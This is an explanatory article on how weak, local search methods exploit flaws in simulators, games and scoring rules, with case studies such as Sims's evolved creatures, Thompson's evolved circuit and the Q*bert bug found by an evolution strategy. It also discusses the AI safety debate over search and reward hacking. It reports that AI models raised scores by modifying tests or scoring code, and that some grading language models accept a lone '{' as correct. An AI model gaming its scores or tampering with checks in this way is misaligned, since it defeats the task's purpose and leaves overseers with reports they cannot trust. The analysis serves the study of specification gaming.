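# How weak, local search methods find exploits in simulators, games and rules

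## What local search is, what an exploit is, and what is disputed

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) described a search program that learned to play the Atari game Q*bert and found a bug worth close to a million points. The program had no access to the game's code. It made small random changes to a player and kept those that scored well, a method that dates from the 1970s.

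Local search makes each new candidate, whether a design, a program or a way of playing a game, by slightly altering a copy of a current one, and it keeps the alterations that raise a score. Engineers use it to design lenses and robot gaits, repair software and train neural networks. Since at least 1994, researchers have also reported searches that raise the score by using a flaw in the simulator, the game or the scoring rule, without doing the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathers 32 surprises, many of this sort, from the work of more than 50 researchers. Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 replies to a call for anecdotes, and people don't send in runs where nothing odd happened, so the collection shows that searches exploit such flaws but gives little idea how often.

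### Propose, score, keep

Luke (2013), in *Essentials of Metaheuristics*, describes these methods as a last resort before random or brute-force search, for problems where you cannot say how to find a good solution but can grade one when you see it. They all repeatedly propose a candidate, score it, and keep something from the result. They differ in how they propose candidates and what they keep.

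Random search generates each candidate independently and records the best so far. Hill climbing keeps one current candidate, makes a small random change to a copy, and adopts the copy if it scores higher. This works well where similar candidates earn similar scores, because small gains can then add up. It stalls at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves, though better ones exist further away. In the Atari experiments, for example, most runs on the submarine game Seaquest settled on diving to the sea floor and firing left and right until the oxygen ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think it is hard for the search to leave this strategy because it scores far better than random play.

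An evolutionary algorithm does the same with a population of candidates. It copies them, varies the copies at random, and produces the next generation from those that score best. The scores are computed automatically by a fitness function, which the researcher chooses. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance it covers before falling.

One branch, evolution strategies, usually works on lists of numbers. In the game experiments, these are the weights of a neural network that serves as the policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. The program adds random noise to the current weights to make several hundred variants, plays the game with each, and ranks them by score. The new weights are a weighted average of the best variants. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes this as biasing the sampling towards the best individuals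 so far. The method needs only a score for each candidate, so it can be used even when no one knows whether an equation for the score exists.

Policy gradients come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward. The policy gives each possible action a probability, and after each batch of trials the method makes the rewarded actions slightly more probable. The slope of the average reward with respect to the policy's weights equals the average of R × ∇ log p, where R is the reward from a trial and ∇ log p is the direction in weight space that most raises the log-probability of what the agent did in that trial. So the method adds up these directions, each multiplied by its reward, and takes a small step along the sum. It keeps the resulting change in action probabilities rather than a whole candidate, which is what hill climbing keeps.

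The two families are closely related. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presented its method as an alternative to policy gradients, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues show that the update rests on the same mathematical identity, with the random variation applied to the network's weights instead of its actions. Suppose a policy has a single weight, now at 2.0. The program plays once with 2.1 and scores 10 points, then once with 1.9 and scores 4. The estimated slope is (10 − 4) / 0.2, or 30 points per unit of weight, so the program raises the weight a little. (The 2017 method uses the ranks of the scores instead of the scores, which reduces the effect of extreme scores.) The calculation doesn't take into account why 2.1 did better, so a bug that raises the score at 2.1 increases the weight just as good play would.

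Global search instead compares all the options, or aims to, and returns the one with the highest score, an operation called argmax. A comment on the essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* sketches such an agent in pseudocode. The agent lists every plan, runs a grader on each, and returns the plan with the top grade. The list includes adversarial plans, which would earn a high grade by fooling the grader. Because the agent checks every plan, it doesn't need a path to the exploit.

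Computing a literal argmax is infeasible for almost any interesting problem. With six joystick inputs, there are more than 10^77 possible sequences of 100 moves. Real systems approximate it at best, by pruning or by guessing where the good plans are. Textbooks also use "global" more loosely, for any method that would reach the best candidate if it ran forever. A hill climber that occasionally makes a very large jump meets that standard. The guarantee is little help in predicting what a five-hour run will find, and the strict meaning, literal argmax, is the one that matters to the dispute.

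### Weak is one thing, local another

People often call these methods weak without separating weakness from locality. A search is weak if it gets few trials or has no knowledge of the system it searches. It is local if it moves by small steps. Random search with few trials is weak but not local. A search can also be local and well informed, as when an engineer uses a simulator's equations to compute the exact slope of the score and follows it, or when a player reads a game's code and then varies one button press at a time.

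A search can be weak in knowledge, in computing power, or in both, and the difference affects how much we can conclude from a case. The Atari program knew nothing about its games, but each training run used 400 processors for ten hours, so it was weak only in knowledge. If such a search finds a bug, one possible explanation is that it tried enough random variants to find most things nearby. A bug found within a few hundred trials would need another explanation, perhaps that the flaw was large and easy to hit.

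### Exploits and the scores behind them

Each of these methods maximizes a proxy score, a number that stands in for what its designer wants. An exploit is a way to score highly that satisfies the measure or the rules as written but defeats their purpose. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for much the same thing, and they had collected around 60 examples by then. Three kinds of exploit recur, and that collection has a clear example of each.

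- Physics bugs are faults in the program that computes what happens in the simulated world. A simulated robot that should have learned to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Errors in a game's own code, such as the one in Q*bert, belong here too.
- Scoring loopholes leave the simulated world intact and the measurements accurate, but the formula rewards the wrong thing. In a task of stacking a red Lego block on a blue one, the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over.
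- Measurement errors arise where the score would be right if the reading behind it were. Human raters judged by camera whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked like a grasp.

The kinds are worth distinguishing because they need different repairs (a patch to the simulator, a better formula, a better instrument). Lehman and colleagues similarly distinguish misspecified fitness functions from bugs that a search reveals. The distinction is not always sharp. Krakovna and colleagues argue that even with simulator bugs the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction, because the designer relied on a false assumption about the world, often without noticing. On that view, a physics bug is also a badly specified task.

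The definition of an exploit depends on a purpose, so the same behavior can be an exploit for one person and a success for another. Researchers who use Atari games to compare learning algorithms want high scores, so they count a loophole that produces them in the algorithm's favor. Someone who wants blocks stacked would count flipping a block as a failure, even if it scores well. Lehman and colleagues note that gaming the measure is often simpler than doing the task, which is a reason to expect exploits in either case. For example, flipping a block takes less skill than picking it up and placing it.

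Writers also call some exploits "extreme," which can mean different things. The score may be far above normal, as in Q*bert, where it was roughly forty times the previous record. The behavior may be far from anything the designer expected. For example, one evolved lens system beat the best earlier designs by only a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 meters thick. The exploit may also consist of a long sequence of exact steps, as with some glitches that speedrunners, players who try to finish a game as fast as possible, perform with precisely timed inputs. An exploit can have one of these properties without the others. Some language models that grade answers mark a lone "{" as correct, so a one-character exploit can earn full marks.

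### What is in dispute

Some writers on AI safety hold that the dangerous exploits come from agents that search over all plans for the one with the highest rating. Such an agent looks for the grader's mistakes because the highest ratings lie there, and a system built another way might largely avoid the problem. Others hold that ordinary selection on a flawed score is enough, because whatever earns reward becomes more common even if no part of the process surveys the alternatives. Krakovna and colleagues write that a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer intended. If so, the strength of the search matters even when nobody builds an agent that searches over all plans.

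Recent systems make the dispute more pressing and harder to settle. NIST, the US standards institute, reports a finding by the evaluation group METR that AI models raised their scores by modifying tests or scoring code. But a model that can do that may well be able to reason about the test before it acts, so the case fits either position. Simpler learners are easier to interpret, so some of the best evidence is old and comes from evolved creatures and small game-playing networks. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) provide a more recent example in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, where they trained a small language model against a flawed judge. Cases like these can help answer three questions.

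A researcher's surprise is not sufficient evidence that local search has found an exploit nobody knew of. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectation, and they point out that it is subjective. A bug can surprise the person running the experiment even if people who play the game already know about it. An exploit is new if nobody, including the designers, had a record of the flaw before the search found it. Hindsight can also make a new exploit seem less novel than it was, since most exploits look obvious once someone has explained them.

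One question is whether local search can find exploits that need many exact steps and add nothing to the score until every step is complete. Lyu and colleagues note that, in their setting, training can reinforce a pattern only if the model produces it and the judge rewards it. The same limit applies to any search that proposes changes, scores them and keeps those that score well. Suppose an exploit needs ten exact joystick moves, with six options for each. If every correct move adds to the score, a search that tries one move at a time needs about 60 attempts on average. If only the complete sequence raises the score, random proposals succeed about once in 60 million attempts, or once in 3.7 quadrillion for twenty moves. Global search or knowledge of the system should have an advantage here, so finding such an exploit by small steps would be the strongest evidence of what local search can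 do.

Finding an exploit may not require the trained agent itself to search. Training is already a search over policies, and the agent it produces may or may not search as well. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible plans, strategies, policies or actions according to some objective. The Q*bert player fits this definition poorly. At each decision, it passes the last few screen images through its network once and takes the joystick action with the highest output. It chooses among a handful of moves without listing plans or forecasting where a move will lead. If such a player can carry out an exploit, the search that found the exploit took place during training, and the player only has to apply the policy it learned.

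## Evolved designs that used errors in simulated physics and quirks of a real chip

In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures that swam, walked and jumped in a simulated world, and his early attempts ran into scoring loopholes and physics bugs. Each creature had a body of rigid blocks connected by joints, and a small network that read sensors and applied forces at the joints. Sims evolved the body and network together. A creature's genome was a set of linked nodes, each of which set the size of a block, the type of joint and the part of the network inside that block. A mutation could therefore lengthen a limb or speed up its rhythm.

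A typical population had 300 creatures. The program tested each one for about ten simulated seconds, kept the best fifth, and replaced the rest with altered copies and combinations of the survivors. Most mutations changed a number slightly, in proportion to its current value. About 60% of the offspring combined the genomes of two parents, which could add an entire limb at once, so some steps were larger than those of a typical local search. But populations that interbreed tend to become uniform, and exchanging parts between nearly identical creatures changes little. A run of 100 generations tested roughly 24,000 creatures and took about three hours on 32 processors.

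The film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the successes from many separate runs. Sims also points viewers to a blooper reel of creatures that do well by cheating in unexpected ways.

### Falling over and twitching

Lehman and colleagues report that the fitness function for movement on land was a creature's average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snakelike movements, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some of them also somersaulted, which carried them further.

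The simulated physics was correct here. A tall body has potential energy, and falling turns it into speed in the real world too. The score counted that speed as locomotion, and it rewarded even the first small steps toward the cheat. When a rigid pole tips over around its foot, its center moves sideways by half the pole's height, so a slightly taller creature covers slightly more ground. Sims prevented this by letting each creature collapse before the test. The simulator ran without friction or muscle force until the creature's center of mass had settled at a stable minimum height, and then began to measure speed.

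The simulator at first calculated motion with Euler's method, which was accurate enough for ordinary movements but accumulated errors when something moved fast. Some swimming creatures rapidly twitched small parts of their bodies, gained energy from these errors, and swam at unrealistic speeds.

A simulator calculates positions and speeds only at moments one time step Δt apart. Euler's method treats the speed and acceleration at each moment as constant until the next. Someone who walked around a circle in short straight lines along its edge would end each line slightly too far out, and these errors would add up because they all point outward. An object that swings back and forth in the simulator gains energy in much the same way.

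The gain is easy to work out for a block on a frictionless spring. This is an illustration and not Sims's code. Let x be the block's position, v its speed, and ω its frequency in radians per second, so that one full swing takes 2π/ω seconds. One step of Euler's method gives:

new x = x + vΔt

new v = v − ω²xΔt

If the block has a mass of 1, its energy is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). After substituting the new values, the terms that contain both x and v cancel, which leaves:

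new E = (1 + (ωΔt)²) × E

A real frictionless spring would keep its energy constant, but the simulated spring's energy grows by the same fraction at every step, wherever the block is in its swing. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, or 100 steps per simulated second, the energy grows as follows.

| Frequency ω | Time for one swing | Energy after 1 second | Energy after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
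| 1 | 6.3 s | × 1.01 | × 1.11 |
| 2 | 3.1 s | × 1.04 | × 1.49 |
| 5 | 1.3 s | × 1.28 | × 12 |
| 10 | 0.63 s | × 2.70 | × 21,000 |

Someone who tested this simulator with a paddle that swings once every six seconds would see a gain of 1% per second and might well accept it. But swinging slightly faster always brings slightly more energy, so a hill climber can get from the first row of the table to the last by small changes.

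In water, drag also removes energy. Suppose it removes 50% per second. The error adds energy at a rate of about ω²Δt, which is 1% per second at ω = 1 and 25% at ω = 5, and exceeds the drag only above about ω = 7. Below that frequency, the twitching part still loses energy, but more slowly than it should, so selection could favor faster twitching before there is any net gain.

Shortening the time step alone would have weakened the exploit without removing it. At 0.005 seconds, the energy of the block with ω = 10 still grows by 65% per second. Sims's finished simulator used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which calculates the acceleration several times within each step, and it shortened the step when the estimated error was too large. On the same spring, with the original step of 0.01 seconds, the standard version of that method loses about one part in 72 million of the energy per step at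 ω = 10, and faster twitching no longer adds energy.

The jumping creatures exploited a bug in the code that detects and handles collisions. If two of a creature's own body parts touched at the corners in a certain way, the resulting error threw it into the air. Unlike the twitch, this exploit has no obvious series of partial gains leading to it. It may not have needed one, since a single contact was enough and a creature with several moving blocks has many chances to hit itself in ten seconds. Once one creature had triggered the bug by accident, selection would favor descendants that triggered it reliably.

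In Sims's cases, the search found one energy leak that gave a small advantage at first and a larger one when exaggerated, and another that a single accidental contact could trigger. Sims concluded that evolving creatures will inevitably find any bug that leaks energy, even rounding errors, but his cases are not evidence about leaks that have neither property.

### Two jumping scores, two cheats

Peter Krčah later bred jumping creatures in a different simulator. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but it occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well without moving.

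To fix this, Krčah scored each creature by how far its initially lowest block rose from the ground during the test, so a tower that stood still scored nothing. Some of the new creatures were still extremely tall, and they scored nearly ten times better than before. When Krčah watched them, he saw a long, thin pole with a few large blocks on top, like a head. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air. Because the foot had started lowest, this counted as a very high jump.

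If the score had measured the height of whichever block was lowest at each moment, the somersault would have earned little, because the head was near the ground while the foot was up. This is much easier to see after watching the creature than when writing the formula. Krčah's repair removed the reward for standing tall, but a pole that turns over lifts its foot by roughly its own length, so the search could still raise the score a little at a time by making the creature taller.

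Krčah found the problem only by looking at the behavior, which would have seemed a great success from the scores alone. More testing against a score does not help when the score itself is faulty.

### Soft robots and the length of a time step

In the spring example, the time step is fixed and only the speed of the movement varies. In a later experiment, a creature's evolved body also determined how accurately the simulator handled it.

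Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved robots made of soft cubes on a grid with room for 1,000. Some cubes expanded and contracted rhythmically, like muscle, while others were passive, either soft or stiff. Fitness was usually the distance the robot's center of mass moved in ten cycles of expansion and contraction. The researchers ran each version of the experiment 35 times, with a population of 30 robots for 1,000 generations.

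Lehman and colleagues report an exploit in a simulator of robots made of cubes. To save computing time, the simulator used a rule of thumb to choose its time step. It treated robots with more cubes as less stable and gave them shorter steps. The search produced robots with only a few cubes, which got long steps. During a long step, a robot's lowest cubes could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then corrected the impossible position by pushing the cubes upward, which gave the robot energy it had not generated. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

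A made-up example shows why the length of the step matters. Suppose a cube moves downward at one meter per second, and the simulator pushes it back like a spring, with a force proportional to its depth. The cube can sink at most a millimeter before the next check if the step is one millisecond, and a centimeter if the step is ten milliseconds. The energy of a compressed spring grows with the square of the compression, so a step ten times longer can release a hundred times as much energy. Losing a few cubes at a time would lengthen the step gradually, so this exploit, too, could bring gains in stages.

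How much one small change to a genome, the stored form of a design, alters the design itself depends on how the program stores it. Cheney and colleagues compared two ways of storing their robots. One listed every cube separately, using 5,000 values per robot, and its robots barely improved over the run. The other used a small network that takes a cube's coordinates and returns its material, and it produced much faster robots. Changing one connection in such a network can reshape or remove an entire region of the body. A local search can therefore make a large change to the design with a small change to the genome, so it is hard to tell from a finished exploit how many steps away it was.

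The researchers fixed the problem by increasing the damping when a robot touched the ground, raising the minimum size of a robot, and adjusting the calculation of the time step. One common type among the published robots, the Jitter, has a long body and moves forward by bouncing its back section up and down, so vibration alone did not show that a robot was exploiting a simulator error.

### Flaws that needed few steps

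Robert Feldt's 1997 aircraft brake is harder to explain by gradual improvement. An aircraft landing on a carrier hooks a cable that runs to two drums, and a program controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted to evolve one that stopped the aircraft quickly and smoothly. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

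Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were producing a force too large for the computer to store. Such a number can roll over to zero, just as a counter with 16 binary digits goes from 65,535 back to 0. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded no force on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, and the program received the score for a perfectly gentle landing.

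A slightly harder pull on the cable puts more stress on the aircraft, so it should score worse, and the penalty should keep growing until the number overflows. Hill climbing from a gentle brake would therefore be unlikely to reach the exploit. The search found it quickly, so some of the random programs at the start, or their early offspring, probably already applied enormous forces. If so, random search might have found the exploit just as well, and the result depended more on how much of the design space gave a false perfect score than on the power of hill climbing. Feldt later proposed using evolution to look for bugs in software, and his work was an early contribution to search-based software engineering.

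A simulator's bug may also have gone unnoticed because nobody had tested it on such strange cases. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the search used the energy it calculated as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms on a single point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model hadn't ruled that out. The physicists changed the model to forbid atoms in the same place, but the next run found very low energies by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

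The model had passed its earlier tests because researchers normally give it arrangements that could exist. A search guided only by the score is not limited to those. Marc Schoenauer met a similar problem when he tried to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard criterion from geophysics as the score. The search found layouts that scored very well, but an expert dismissed them as chaotic piles of rock that nobody with any experience of seismic data would accept. The carbon case also shows that a patch may not bring the search back to sensible designs, because it removes one region of false high scores and the search can move to another.

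In the game NERO, released in 2005, evolution exploited a bug that some people already knew about. Players train a team of robots that evolve while the game is running, and they can set up walls so that the robots learn to walk around obstacles. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls, because of a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial engine on which the game was built. The search had no access to what others knew about the bug, so it found the exploit independently. The wiggle evolved consistently, which suggests that the exploit was easy to reach.

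The accounts of the Krčah, Feldt, Punch and NERO cases in Lehman and colleagues come from people involved in the work and include few figures on how many candidates each search tried, so they're weak evidence about how many trials it takes to find an exploit.

### A circuit that worked on one chip

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used no simulator and left far better records. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how he evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that can be rewired by loading new settings into its memory. The chip has 64 × 64 cells, each of which can perform a simple logic operation on signals from its neighbors. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner.

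The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock or external components. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. Many people thought 100 such cells couldn't do it.

A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. The population had 50 circuits and evolved for 5,000 generations, with an average of 2.7 mutations in each new string. Many offspring also combined two parents, but the population, like Sims's creatures, became genetically uniform, and did so before the scores began to rise. The experiment ran about 250,000 five-second tests over two to three weeks, while the number of possible settings exceeds 10^541.

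To score a circuit, Thompson played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and compared its average output voltages for the two tones. A larger difference earned a higher score, so even tiny improvements counted. Earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below the level that counts as a logical 1, had failed. This comparison is close to a direct test of whether rewarding partial progress helps, although Thompson doesn't report the failed experiments in detail.

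The measurement also needed a correction, because the instrument that averaged the voltage gave slightly different readings for the two tones even when a circuit only passed its input straight to its output. The correction factors for the two tones differ by less than 1%. Without them, these useless circuits became a local optimum that the search could not leave. Such a small error was enough to create an exploit because no other circuit did any better at that stage.

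None of the 50 random circuits at the start could do the task. The best one produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit roughly copied the input. By generation 650, it held its output high for most of the 1 kHz tone. The waveforms around generation 2,550 would have looked absurd to a digital designer, but they scored better than earlier ones. The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

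To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that fixed a randomly chosen cell at a constant value, tested the circuit and kept the change if performance held up. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection that could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when the program fixed them. Fixing one of them had a severe effect even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

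The input wave alternates between high and low, and the circuit bases its answer on how long the high part lasts. Later measurements found no activity in the circuit during the high part, yet the output was correct within 200 nanoseconds of its end. A simulation didn't reproduce the behavior, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. One guess was that a small charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the silicon.

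The run's history shows how the search reached such an effect. The first circuit that responded to the frequency at all differed from its immediate ancestor only in details such as where a cell took an input that it didn't use. On a logic diagram, the two circuits are identical. An engineer designing on paper would have no reason to try the change, since it should make no difference. The program tried it because it was a small change to the settings, and kept it because the measured output improved.

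### One chip or every chip

The circuit was a success for Thompson, who wanted to find out what evolution could do if it was free to use all of the silicon's physical behavior. It distinguished the tones using real properties of the chip, whereas the twitching swimmers depended on energy that existed only in a faulty calculation. But an engineer who needs a design that works on every chip of the same model would consider the circuit a failure, because those properties vary with the chip and its temperature.

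The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C that it had experienced during evolution. Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows in the evening. At both temperatures, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations the performance was perfect again. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same type. So the search had fitted the design to one piece of silicon, although the population contained enough variation to adapt quickly.

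As a remedy, Thompson planned to test every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would do badly on the others. He thought this could make a general solution easier to evolve than a specialized one, but he wasn't certain, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

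People who train robot controllers in simulation now use much the same idea, called domain randomization. They randomly vary properties such as friction, mass and motor strength between trials, so that a policy that relies on one exact value scores worse on the others. Many also subtract a penalty for abrupt changes in the motor commands, which would have lowered the score for rapid twitching. But varying the conditions can't remove an error that all the variants share. If every version of the simulator uses Euler's method with the same time step, twitching adds energy in all of them, whatever the friction. Running the trained controller on the physical robot, or in a second simulator with a different numerical method, would expose the problem.

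## An evolution strategy that found an unknown bug in the game Q*bert

Chrabaszcz and colleagues at the University of Freiburg kept better records than most of the researchers who evolved simulated creatures. They published their algorithm, their code and the scores of individual training runs on eight Atari games, so readers can examine how much finding the bug depended on luck.

Q*bert is a 1982 arcade game, and the researchers used a version for the Atari 2600. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's color by landing on it, while a purple snake called Coily chases them. The Farama Foundation's documentation for the test environment lists six possible actions. The player scores points by changing cubes to the right color, defeating enemies and completing a level.

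### One round of the search

The policy was a network with about 1.7 million weights, initially random. Its input was the last four screen images, reduced to 84 × 84 gray pixels, and it chose an action on every fourth frame. In each round, the program made 798 variants by adding Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve centered on zero) to every weight. It played one game with each variant and replaced the current weights with a weighted average of the best 50.

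As a formula:

new θ = θ + σ × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here θ is the list of current weights and σ is the step size. The noise that produced the best variant is ε₁, the noise behind the second best is ε₂, and so on. The variant at rank i gets the share

wᵢ = (ln 50.5 − ln i) / S

where S is the sum of ln 50.5 − ln i over all 50 ranks, about 47.6, so that the shares add up to 1. The best variant gets 8.2%, the tenth gets 3.4% and the fiftieth gets 0.02%.

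The formula uses only the variants' ranking, so a variant that comes first with a million points has the same influence as one that comes first by ten points. When the first variant hit the bug, the program therefore added only 8.2% of that variant's noise to the current weights, and the next round could easily have lost the discovery. The final policy could still trigger the bug, which suggests that many variants hit it, probably over several rounds.

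The steps were also small. With 1.7 million weights, the noise in one variant is almost unrelated to the noise in another, so most of it cancels in the average. Each update moves the network only about a fifth as far as the noise moves a typical variant.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues first included a standard procedure for adjusting the step size, σ, during the run. With so many weights and so few rounds, σ hardly changed, so the search could not switch to larger jumps when it got stuck.

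"Back to Basics: Benchmarking Canonical Evolution Strategies for Playing Atari" reports up to "thousands" of rounds per run. At 798 games per round, a thousand rounds make 798,000 games and five thousand make about 4 million, so a run included roughly one million to several million games.

Some of the settings also favored exploits. The researchers let each training game continue until the player had lost all its lives, to allow strategies that span several lives. Many others end the game at the first death. A game could last 25,000 decisions, or 100,000 frames, almost half an hour of play. The researchers also left the rewards at full size, whereas others often limit each one to between −1 and 1.

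### A jump that costs no life

In one solution, the player collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until Coily is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, which earns points, and the player starts the cycle again.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that the player loses a life with each jump but earns enough points from Coily's death to gain another. Lehman and colleagues instead describe a known bug in which the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter helped write both papers, so the second account may be their correction of the first.

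Players' descriptions support the second account. The Atari Compendium's Q*BERT page, a catalog of the game's quirks, credits the player Tom E. Swingle with a nearly identical trick. If you jump off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind, you keep your life, and you can repeat this until the score counter rolls over. The Freiburg version needs a jump to the left. In a forum thread that mckafka99 (2018) started, a player posting as FujiSkunk also described jumping off the top without losing a life, and said it works every time.

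Whichever explanation is right, a local search can easily reach this exploit. A variant that baits Coily once scores more than an otherwise equal one that doesn't, and each repetition adds more points.

### The blinking platforms

In the other solution, the player completes the first level normally, but the game doesn't move on to the second. The platforms blink, the player hops around apparently at random, and the score climbs until time runs out, reaching close to a million. The counter on the screen only goes up to 99,999, so it rolls over repeatedly.

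Lehman and colleagues give the previous best as about 24,000, which was a record for programs. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, list a human world record of 2.4 million. They note that people set such records over several hours, while the Freiburg program had less than half an hour per game.

The researchers trained three networks on the game and tested each final policy in 30 games. The policies averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. Only the first run had found the blinking platforms, and its final policy failed to trigger them in 22 of the 30 test games. The average and spread of its scores are consistent with eight games scoring just under a million and 22 scoring a few thousand. Without the bug, this network was probably a worse player than the one that averaged 16,673.

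The 30 test games differed only in whether the player waited for up to 30 actions at the start, and for how many. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that the Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result. The policy is deterministic too, since it always takes the action with the highest output. It would therefore trigger the bug either every time or never for a given delay. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend a stricter test, in which the emulator randomly repeats the player's previous action a quarter of the time. A policy that fails after most changes in the starting delay would probably do even worse on that test.

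The search found the bug fairly late. The researchers also saved each network after at most two of the ten hours. The best of the three then scored exactly 8,000 points in each of its 30 test games, so none of them could have been triggering the bug at that stage.

### Whether anyone knew about it

Lehman and colleagues call the second bug previously unknown and add that even the game's original developers hadn't heard of it. But those developers had worked on the arcade game, not the home version. One of them, Warren Davis, told the BBC that he didn't know the home version's code and doubted that the arcade game would behave the same way ("AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game"). The fact that he hadn't heard of the bug is therefore weak evidence that it was new.

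Some players said they had seen the bug before. FujiSkunk wrote that it had happened often enough to be recognizable as a bug, usually after tugging the joystick while the game was adding up the end-of-level bonus. Coily was always on the board when it happened. FujiSkunk could never trigger it reliably, always died soon afterward, and hadn't noticed the extra points. In another thread LS650 (2018) started, a player recalled seeing it once on a real console. Both wrote after the news had broken, so they may have fitted their memories to the story. Others who had played the game for years had never seen the bug.

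Apparently, a few players had stumbled on the bug, but nobody had recorded it or noticed that it was worth points. The search found the exploit independently, as happened with the wall-climbing bug in NERO.

Some players suspected a fault in the emulator. By early April 2018, a player who posts as gsampson35 had ruled that out by reproducing the glitch on a console. To trigger it, a player copies the program's moves through the first level, pauses for a split second when the level ends, and then moves. The Atari Compendium also reports that the pause is necessary. Without it, a red Coily appears and the game soon goes on to the next round.

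The cause is still uncertain, but in July 2020 a player who posts as ChildOfCv proposed one in the thread that LS650 started. The game keeps the timer for the end-of-level bonus in memory directly after a row-by-row list of the enemies' horizontal positions. Coily picks his next square when his countdown reaches 7 and jumps there when it reaches 0. When a level ends, the game freezes him for a while by setting the countdown to 32. If he had already picked a square, the countdown passes 7 a second time, so he picks another and lands two squares away.

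In the program's game, Coily was just above the bottom row when the level ended. ChildOfCv guesses that the double move put him in a nonexistent row below the pyramid. The game would then keep writing his position into the next place in memory, which holds the bonus timer, so the timer would never reach zero and the level would never end.

ChildOfCv called this just a theory and hadn't checked it by looking at the memory during the glitch. The theory also doesn't explain the split-second pause. If it is right, the exploit needs less precision than the result suggests, because the level only has to end with the two characters in suitable places and Coily in the second half of his usual 14-step countdown.

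### What the same algorithm missed

The algorithm that found this bug failed to learn some basic parts of other games. The table compares its three runs with three runs of OpenAI's 2017 evolution strategy, which the Freiburg team reimplemented. The scores for random and human play come from Toromanoff and colleagues.

| Game | Random play | Freiburg strategy | Rival strategy | Usual human baseline |
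|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 189 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 | 13,455 |
| Seaquest | 88 | 2,850; 1,203; 947 | 1,424; 1,040; 960 | 42,055 |
| Enduro | 0 | 87; 77; 69 | 115; 80; 58 | 861 |

In Seaquest, most runs of both strategies stayed on the sea floor and never learned to surface for oxygen. A likely reason is that a submarine that goes only halfway up loses chances to shoot and still runs out of air. The score improves only when a variant surfaces in time and then goes back to shooting. The time random variation needs to find such a behavior rises steeply with the number of changes that must occur together before the score improves.

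In most runs of Enduro, a racing game, the agent learned to keep the car in the middle of the road and accelerate. The car sometimes hit other cars and bounced back. Steering around them would have required more complex behavior.

The algorithm had a similar limitation in Alien. The player learned to pick up an item that makes it invincible and then wait where new enemies appear, collecting points for each one. But it couldn't detect when the invincibility ended.

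The blinking platforms were easier to reach in one respect. Because every cube on the first level earns points, as does finishing the level, ordinary selection for good play brought the network to the point where the bug can occur. After that, only the pause and the next hop had to happen by chance.

The bait-and-jump loop leads away from the bug, because a player that keeps baiting Coily never finishes the first level, and the platforms can start to blink only after that. One exploit can be a local optimum that stops a search from finding a much better one. Toromanoff and colleagues saw a similar but lower-scoring trap in Bank Heist, where an agent trained by a different method collected the same bonus over and over until time ran out.

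### One success in three runs

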